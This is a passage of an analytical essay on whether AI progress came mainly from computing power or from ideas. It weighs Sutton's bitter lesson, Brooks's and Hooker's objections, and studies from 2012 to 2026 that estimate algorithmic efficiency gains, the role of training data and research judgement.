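Sutton named search and learning as the two kinds of method that keep improving with more computation, and gave four examples. In chess, deep search beat Kasparov while most researchers in the field were trying to program human understanding of the game. In Go, people put enormous effort into avoiding search, but that effort proved useless once programs could search on a large scale and learn from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Early vision programs looked for edges or simple solid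 shapes, and later ones looked for hand-designed features. Neural networks that learn their own features have replaced all of these.

Sutton's account simplifies the history. Hsu gave chess knowledge priority over speed when he redesigned Deep Blue's chip, and Harpy, which met ARPA's target for speech in 1976, relied on a hand-built grammar. Hanson's objection to Moravec's examples also applies to Sutton's four, which all come from fields where people already expected faster computers to help.

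More computation also doesn't improve every kind of search. Japan's Fifth Generation machines searched thousands of times faster than their predecessors and achieved little. In the SAT experiment, twenty years of better hardware did not help Knuth's older type of solver, while his newer type solved three times as many problems. Sutton allows for this in his essay, writing that the computing helped when "a means was found to put it to good use". McCarthy could have replied that finding the means was the hard part.

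### How Sutton's claim differs from Moravec's

Sutton's essay is about which methods work best as computing power grows, whereas Moravec was explaining why AI made so little progress between 1960 and 1990, so either could be right even if the other is wrong.

If researchers in the 1970s had enough computing power for useful learning programs but spent their careers writing rules, Sutton's lesson would hold, and AI would have stagnated because they chose poor methods. Some evidence supports this possibility. A KL-10 could have trained NETtalk or LeCun's digit reader, and the milestone learning systems of 1960 needed less than a second of computing.

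Moravec's explanation of the stagnation could be correct even if Sutton's lesson were false. That would be the case if the old computers were too weak for any method, and programs like Cyc turned out to work best once machines could reason quickly with millions of hand-written rules.

The two claims are even in tension. From the KA-10 of 1968 to the Sun-3 of 1986, the speed of a typical AI machine rose about fivefold. At that rate a tenfold increase takes about 25 years, so a hand-built shortcut that made a program ten times faster would have stayed useful for most of a career. If Moravec was right about the freeze, researchers who treated their computing power as fixed were right about their own situation. Their mistake was continuing to do so after the late 1980s, when speed began to rise quickly.

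### Where the human design went

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that deep learning had moved the human contribution elsewhere instead of removing it. A convolutional network recognizes an object anywhere in a picture because people designed it to. He thought that learning this ability from examples would multiply the computation by "many orders of magnitude". People also choose the rest of the network's structure, decide how to train it, and assemble and label the examples.

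As an example of what happens when designers leave something out, Brooks described a network trained for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45-mph speed limit sign. A person knows that stop signs are red and can recognize red in very different light. The network failed to learn this from tens of millions of pictures. Brooks thought that collecting a better set of pictures would be "just as much building knowledge in" as programming the ability directly.

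Later results support Sutton on convolution, at least for those with enough computing power. In 2020 Google researchers tested a transformer that had no convolutional filters. It did worse than convolutional networks after training on about a million pictures, but better after training on 300 million. So convolution had substituted for data and computation, as Sutton would expect. It was very useful in 1989, when LeCun had 7,291 images of digits to train on and a Sun-4 workstation.

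Brooks was right that labelling is human work, but ImageNet took far less of it than Cyc did. As a compromise, one reader of Brooks's reply suggested building in knowledge that "constrains incorrect solutions but not correct solutions". Convolution fits that description well. It rules out incorrect solutions, such as networks that can recognize a 7 only in one corner of the picture.

Brooks also objected to the computing power and energy required. Moore's law was slowing, and a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Another reader pointed out that people take about 10,000 hours to master a skill. At 20 watts, the brain uses 200 kilowatt-hours in that time, as much as the car's computers use in 80 hours. Brooks answered that children learn many concepts in a few seconds, while a deep learning system may need millions of examples.

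Training computation kept growing despite the slowdown, but Brooks correctly expected that only very large companies would be able to pay for it. Cost matters for Moravec's period too, because Sutton's lesson relies on computing becoming cheap and is little help to a researcher who cannot buy the computing the method needs.

### Machines that favour certain ideas

Computers may also influence which ideas researchers have. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, traced symbolic AI's reliance on search to the design of ordinary computers, in which one fast processor works through a large, mostly idle memory. A brain instead has a huge number of slow parts working at once. Search suited the computers, and Lisp made it easy to program, since a dozen lines could replace hundreds of lines of machine code. Lisp also made it convenient to describe the world as named objects with links between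 them. Researchers then wrote many pages about how to record that penguins are birds but cannot fly, a problem that Brooks thought came largely from this format.

Brooks nearly reversed Moravec's argument about the effect of faster machines. He thought steady improvements in hardware had let researchers search a little further each year and feel they were making progress. Moravec believed that AI had just been through a long freeze in computing power, but Brooks wrote that such a freeze would soon have shown that programs relying on search had "very serious problems".

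The historical record supports Moravec on processor speed, which barely rose during the 1960s. Brooks was thinking partly of memory and time-sharing, which improved a great deal around 1970. He argued that these improvements worsened the neglect of vision by drawing researchers away from the physical world. A researcher at a terminal could work continuously on a program about imaginary blocks, while connecting a program to a real camera or robot made the work ten to a hundred times slower.

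Brooks also gave an example of a new idea overcoming a shortage of computing power. The first programs for DARPA's self-driving land vehicle tried to build a three-dimensional model of the road and plan a path through it, but the models were often badly wrong. Under pressure to give demonstrations with only the computers on board, two teams dropped the model. Their programs found the road in the camera picture and steered to stay on it, and the vehicles drove successfully. A group with much faster computers might have kept trying to improve the model.

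In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) applied a similar argument to neural networks. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available machines and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Most components of deep learning existed by 1989, but ordinary processors were badly suited to it. Training a network requires multiplying huge tables of numbers, which these processors fetch from memory through a narrow channel. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

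This improves on Moravec's explanation, because MIPS measure how much computing a machine does but not which kind it does well. But Hooker should not have grouped the Connection Machine with hardware that suited logic and not neural networks. One model, the CM-2, trained NETtalk about 4,000 times as fast as a Sun-3, though very few neural network researchers could use a CM-2.

If hardware determines which methods succeed, Sutton's four cases may partly reflect which chips were available. Hooker described a later example, capsule networks, which were meant to recognize objects from any angle. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the chips that had made other networks fast, so few people had the resources to find out how good they were. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that the hardware lottery also speeds up progress on methods that suit the hardware, by concentrating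 effort on them. According to *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), researchers can influence the design of hardware as well as adapt to it.

The hardware lottery explains the delay between 1986 and 2010 better than it explains the success that followed. Nvidia did not design its early graphics processors for neural networks, so the networks had no unfair advantage on them. Neural networks had also done well on Warp and the GF11, which were very different machines. We cannot tell from the hardware lottery how many other methods from the same decades still lack a suitable chip.

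### Sutton's doubts about language models

Many people now cite Sutton's essay as a reason to train ever larger language models. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this in *Richard Sutton* in September 2025, Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether such models follow his lesson, since they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expected them to reach the limits of the text on the internet and then lose to programs that learn from their own experience, which would be another case of the bitter lesson.

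Sutton mainly objected that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world. Nothing in an ordinary conversation shows the model whether its answer was right, so he thought it had no real goal and no way to keep learning. Patel replied that a model trained on text could be the starting point for learning from experience, because it already gets some answers right and trainers can reward those. He pointed to the models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

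Sutton granted that a program can have a goal in mathematics, where it either finds a proof or doesn't. But he said that in every earlier case, people could also have started with human knowledge and added a scalable method later, and in practice they got locked into relying on human knowledge. His example of the alternative was AlphaZero, which learned Go without human games and became stronger than AlphaGo, which had used them.

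By May 2026, Sutton was calling large-scale training on text a "dead end" for superintelligence, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026). He has a stake in the answer. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build programs that learn continually. His forecast is about what will replace language models, so their success so far cannot refute it. But the lock-in he warned about has not stopped companies from adding trial-and-error training to models first trained on text.

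Sutton told Patel that the bitter lesson was an observation about one period of seventy years and "doesn't necessarily have to apply to the next 70 years". It also shouldn't be used as a law to explain the stagnation, because it summarizes that history and so isn't independent evidence about it.

### Knowledge learned from text

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a piece of text. It assigns a probability to every possible token and compares these with the token that actually follows. Backpropagation then adjusts the model to make that token more likely. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. Having learned something about strings helps a model predict the next word in "you can pull a wagon with a string, but you can't". Minsky had used the fact that you can pull things with a string but not push them as an example of what computers did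 not know.

Lenat and Feigenbaum were therefore right that a capable program needs an enormous amount of knowledge, including the ordinary kind that people rarely state, but wrong to think that people would have to spend a decade entering knowledge by hand before a program could learn much by reading. A language model starts with random weights and learns by reading from the beginning. In language models, computation replaced most of the labour of writing rules, which Lenat and Feigenbaum had seen as the bottleneck.

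It did not replace the text. Patel mentioned models trained on trillions of tokens. At about four bytes each, one trillion tokens take up 4 terabytes, over a thousand times the 3 gigabytes that Cyc's rules might occupy. Much of that text is repetition and error, but its size is close to the "terabytes of accumulated knowledge" that Moravec thought human intelligence required. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 17,000 years to read a trillion tokens.

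Language models needed the text of the web as well as chips and algorithms. A laboratory in 1975 with a modern data centre and a full description of the transformer would still have had almost nothing to train a language model on. A trillion tokens is about 750 billion words, and a typist working full time at 60 words a minute would take over 100,000 years to enter them. That is about fifty times the labour that went into Cyc.

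This counts against blaming the failures of language programs between 1960 and 1990 on a lack of computing power alone. It matters much less for Moravec's argument about robot vision, because a camera can supply as many pictures as a program can process, and less still for games, which need no outside data.

Computing power did indirectly help to create the text. During Moravec's freeze, most of the progress in electronics went into cheap machines. These later ended up in homes and offices, where people used them to write the web. If the same progress had produced only faster supercomputers for a few laboratories, AI researchers might have had their hardware much earlier but waited much longer for the text.

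### Open problems and easy questions in 2026

McCarthy thought AI would have to wait for people with ideas, and mathematics seemed to need them too. But in December, djbinder (2026) reported in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open mathematical problems in the previous few months. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic settled the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, working with the company's internal models.

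*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them in October. Each took fairly little computation, an average of three hours of ordinary computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. Blind search could not have done this with so little computation because of the combinatorial explosion. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 21% were counterexamples, which a program might find by checking many cases.

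In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote of the "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers. Some of the papers' older ideas came from people. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer described finding a favourite technique that he and a colleague had published in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The model had learned the technique and applied it to other problems.

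In the ideas-first view, people have to supply insight before computers can be of much use. The results of 2026 show that a computer can produce insight too, after enough training on what people have written. They also weaken Hanson's objection that Moravec had picked fields where speed happened to matter. Mathematics and common sense were supposed to be different, but methods that depend on huge amounts of computation have now succeeded in both.

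But researchers could not have used these methods between 1960 and 1990. Training a model like GPT-6 Astra would have taken a 1-MIPS computer about 30 trillion years, and a machine a thousand times as fast would still have needed 30 billion years. They also lacked the transformer and the training text, so the model's success cannot show which shortage held them back most. It also does not rule out McCarthy's belief that some undiscovered program would need far less computing power.

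McCarthy and Moravec both noticed that computers did worst at what small children do well, so easy questions are a useful comparison. SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning with written questions, and nine people without special training averaged 83.7%. Its makers have since crossed out the statement that people outperform every model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) also includes pictures. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly on every repeated try and close variant. The researchers built the test from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it exaggerates how often models fail at ordinary easy tasks.

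Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Moravec always said that seeing was harder for computers than reasoning, and this pattern supports him. His usual explanation, a lack of computing power, no longer fits as well, because the computers that train these models are far more powerful than his estimate of a human brain. Some of what is missing now is probably a better method or better training pictures.

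## Measuring the shares of hardware and algorithms since 2012

Moravec and McCarthy had no good way to measure how much AI owed to faster computers and how much to better ideas. Since 2012, researchers have trained hundreds of neural networks on the same standard tests and reported how much computation each one took, which makes rough measurements possible.

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress in terms of computing power, as a compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a new method reduces the training compute needed to match an older method's performance. If the old method takes 10¹⁸ operations to reach a certain score and the new one takes 2.5 × 10¹⁷, the gain is 4, because a laboratory that kept the old method would need four times as much computing power to reach the same score.

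### From 44-fold to 22,000-fold

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained well-known image-recognition networks. By 2019, the best of them matched AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less computation than AlexNet had needed in 2012, which means the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, hardware improving at the Moore's law rate of one doubling every two years would have gained about elevenfold.

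Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for text, using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They compared the models by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A loss of 5.3 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it had to choose among e<sup>5.3</sup>, or about 200, equally likely tokens. Loss falls as a model gets more weights and more text to learn from, and Ho and colleagues fitted a curve of this form:

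loss = *A* / *N*<sup>α</sup> + *B* / *D*<sup>β</sup>

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of tokens in the training text, and the other letters are constants. The paper represents better methods by letting each weight and each token count for a little more every year. The best fit implied that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

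Over nine years, this compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues estimate that training compute grew about a millionfold between 2014 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates about ten-millionfold growth since 2012. If every tenfold improvement counts equally, computing power contributed about 60% of the combined growth and better methods about 40%. Ho and colleagues also calculated the shares by adding the improvements one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each contributed. By this method, larger models and more text accounted for 60% to 95% of the progress.

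These shares favour Moravec, but the figure of 22,000 is an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues noted that nothing in their data directly showed a gain of even 10,000. They also warned that some new methods might help much less in small models, and that their calculation could not separate better algorithms from better training text.

### Looking for the 22,000

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to reproduce the gain by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which first appeared in November 2025. In tests called ablations, they took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with its older version, and measured how much more computation the network then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

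Most of the changes helped little. The modern type of unit gave a gain of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44. Different schedules for shrinking the weight changes during training made a difference of less than 5%. The largest gain, 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the network's signals at a steady size.

The gains also overlapped. Four changes since 2017 should together have given a 3.55-fold gain, but the measured gain was 1.33-fold. From an LSTM to a modern transformer, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compared measuring a change separately to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts do not suit the engine, so the test would exaggerate the modern engine's contribution.

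They could not easily test better training text, better ways of dividing text into tokens, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Including generous published estimates for these three brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with the computer

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same text. The transformer's advantage grew as the target loss fell. To reach a loss of 5.3, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM. To reach a loss of 4.4, equivalent to choosing among about 80 tokens, it needed 29 times less.

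The reason is that the transformer improves slightly faster than the LSTM as computation increases. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can get its loss below a floor, which the researchers estimated at 1.9. Ten times the computation reduced the transformer's loss above that floor by about 19%, and the LSTM's by about 14%. On the fitted curves, the gain from switching to a transformer nearly doubles each time the LSTM's computation grows tenfold.

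A second change also depended on scale. A laboratory with a fixed computing budget must choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase on a larger model. With a hundred times the computation, a laboratory following their formula would make the model about 29 times as large and use about 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the laboratory should increase both about tenfold. The mistake made little difference in small models but mattered more as models grew.

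Extending these trends to a typical large budget of 2023, about 10²² operations, Gundlach and colleagues got the following gains:

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better division of the budget between weights and text | 3.7 |
| Mixture of experts and all the smaller changes | 2.6 |
| Total | About 3,360 |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total if every tenfold gain counts equally, and the switch to transformers alone accounts for 72%. The total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000. Better text or many small, untested improvements might explain the difference.

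The total is very uncertain. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the researchers extended their curves to budgets roughly 100,000 times as large as the ones they tested. Changing the measured difference between the two designs' rates of improvement by 25% in either direction gives totals of 485 and 35,860. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers well, while few have done the same for LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The conclusion that most of the gain depends on scale is more certain than the size of the gain, because the two changes accounted for the larger share in all these checks.

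### What a weak computer hides

If this is roughly right, the contributions of hardware and ideas can't be fully separated. The transformer was an idea, but most of its measured value exists only on large computers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) compares laboratories of different sizes using an earlier version of the MIT figures. From 2017 to 2025, better methods gave a gain of about 21,400-fold to laboratories whose computing budgets grew with the field, but 155-fold to a laboratory that stayed at 10¹⁸ operations.

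Researchers with weak machines could therefore have tried one of the best methods and seen no advantage. If the two fitted curves also held for much smaller networks, they would cross at roughly 10¹³ operations, or about four months of computing at 1 MIPS. Below that point, the LSTM would perform better. Nobody tested networks that small for this comparison, but Karpathy's miniature transformer also did worse than LeCun's 1989 network.

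Reinforcement learning for reasoning may be a similar case. A program learns from rewards only if it sometimes earns them, and a small language model may almost never solve the problems it could learn from. Forethought considers the evidence for this suggestive but not conclusive.

Faster computers may therefore make good ideas easier to recognize. Forethought imagines that nobody had invented the transformer before 2026. Even a badly built transformer might then beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and its inventor would almost certainly notice the improvement. Moravec similarly argued about flight that with enough power, people can learn from bad aeroplanes.

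McCarthy's side could answer that a careful researcher can compare designs at several small sizes and look at the trend. Gundlach's team did not need a giant computer to see that transformers improve faster, since their final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. But even these small experiments used budgets of around 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations, which would take between 32 and 3,200 years at 1 MIPS.

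### Rival estimates

Some researchers think the original estimate of algorithmic progress in language models was much too high. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for a bias in the data might reduce the estimate about tenfold. If laboratories tend to spend most on their best methods, a statistical comparison can credit those methods with gains that came from the spending.

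Others get higher figures by measuring what models can do instead of their loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single scale of ability for 179 models. They used three families of models from Meta to estimate how much ability rises with computation when the method stays the same. The best models had improved by about 0.30 points a year more than their larger budgets could explain. Multiplying the computation by e, or about 2.7, was worth 0.168 points, so the yearly gain was

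e<sup>0.30/0.168</sup> ≈ 6.

The range was 1 to 50, because one of the three families gave a very different result from the other two. The calculation also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, which the MIT experiments contradict.

The improvement may have come mainly from better training data rather than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a typical training method and a typical public collection of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest text gave a gain of 12 over the oldest, and the newest method a gain of 3.7. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection came from a far larger part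 of the web, filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model.

This result supports the knowledge-first view more than either of its rivals, though here the knowledge came from choosing what the program reads rather than from writing rules for it. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had already made a similar argument, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* now treats it as a serious possibility. But the result may not hold for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from a lot of mediocre text. Patel and Han also think that the main value of newer methods was to keep very large training runs from breaking down, which small experiments cannot show.

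| Source | What it compares | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on text, 2012–2023 | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss on text, extrapolated, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Ability on 38 tests | 6 (range 1–50) |
| Patel and Han | Easy questions, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6 |

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list a newer estimate of a factor of 10 a year for all improvements to methods, including those made after the main training run. The figures measure different things, so they need not agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that even some well-known estimates that agree measure different things, such as the cost of training a model and the cost of running it.

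The measured rate of progress also depends on the model chosen as the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models seems to gain 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but shows no yearly progress when compared with an ordinary transformer, because its advantage over the transformer stays constant at a factor of 2.

### A formula for the hardware-first view

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, wrote down a model that comes very close to Moravec's position. If *A* is the efficiency of the best algorithms and *E* is the computation researchers spend on experiments, then

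rate of change of *A* ∝ *A*<sup>1−β</sup> × *E*<sup>λ</sup>.

A positive β allows for ideas getting harder to find, and λ determines how much extra experiments help. The formula has no term for the number or talent of the researchers. In the long run, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to that of *E*, so if computing power for experiments grows half as fast, algorithms improve half as fast.

Whitfill and colleagues assumed this relationship because it is plausible and simple, so their model is not evidence that Moravec was right. They did test the model's assumption that extra computation helps different families of models by about the same proportion, and it held reasonably well in two families. They also estimated that better algorithms yield a gain of about 3.5 times per year.

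The way companies spend their computing power makes the assumption more believable. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of its products, with the rest going into experiments and other training runs. Counting only the final runs therefore misses most of the computation behind a new model, including the computation used to find the algorithms.

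If the formula had held during Moravec's freeze, a group whose computing power stayed the same would have kept finding better methods, but more and more slowly. The historical evidence is unclear. Backpropagation became popular near the end of the freeze, when the formula would predict the slowest progress for such a group, but the number of researchers and computers was growing, and with it the total number of experiments.

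### Judgement in place of computing power

Good judgement about which experiments to run can also save computation. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this saving by giving AI models and 24 experienced researchers the same kind of problem, such as choosing training text or making a model resist harmful requests. Each participant could use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours. Participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same AI programmer did all the coding, so programming skill could not affect the comparison.

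If the best human expert on a task needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's judgement is worth a factor of 2 in computing power. GPT-4, from 2023, had a factor of 0.03, so the expert needed about 3% as much computation as it did. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The difference in judgement between the worst and best researchers in the study was therefore worth about as much as a computer 85 times as fast. Since December 2025, the factor for the best models has doubled about every three months.

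Thinking longer may help too. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran, it often wrote down numerical predictions and decided in advance when to abandon an experiment. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, although the margin of error is wide enough to include no improvement at all. McCarthy had said that AI researchers spend most of their time thinking about what the computer has done, and this result is weak evidence that such thinking can replace some computation.

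But *TasteVal* tested only a limited kind of judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs, and found no truly new component in any of them. The human experts' submissions were also combinations or modifications of known methods. The participants did not choose their own problems, and they could quickly check whether a change had helped. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the factor fell by about half for both models they tried, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

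Models do worse when they must judge an idea without running it. Anthropic asked AI safety researchers to choose the better research proposal in each of 92 pairs, and estimates that other researchers would agree with their choices 77% of the time. The best model Anthropic tested agreed 60% of the time. McCarthy's "Einsteins" would have needed to be able to judge untested ideas and also to think of them.

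### Applying the results to 1960–1990

At full speed, an H100 performs about 10²⁰ operations in forty hours. A 1 MIPS computer would need more than 4 million years to do the same. An 85-fold difference in judgement is small by comparison. On an old computer, it would have mattered only for problems the machine could already nearly handle, such as reading digits.

The modern studies also provide no direct evidence about most AI research of the period. They cover neural networks that learn from examples, and nobody has a measure like loss for comparing programs such as SHRDLU and MYCIN. Nearly all the learning programs of those decades used far less computation than the smallest networks in the MIT experiments.

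The gains from better algorithms depended on scale long before neural networks. A simple way to sort a list of *n* items compares every item with every other, which takes about *n*² steps, while a better method takes about *n* × log₂ *n*. For 1,000 items, the better method is 100 times as fast, which saves about one second on a computer that runs a million steps a second. For a million items, it is 50,000 times as fast and cuts the time from more than eleven days to 20 seconds. Ho and colleagues cite a survey of over 100 families of algorithms in which better methods also tended to matter more for larger problems. A programmer whose computer could hold only a short list had less reason to look for better methods.

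Ideas were worth more on small machines than estimates starting in 2012 suggest. At 10¹⁶ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain from algorithms of only about 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would provide. But their baseline was an LSTM already trained by backpropagation. Backpropagation alone saved a factor of about 6,500 in a network the size of NETtalk, and no estimate that starts in 2012 includes that gain.
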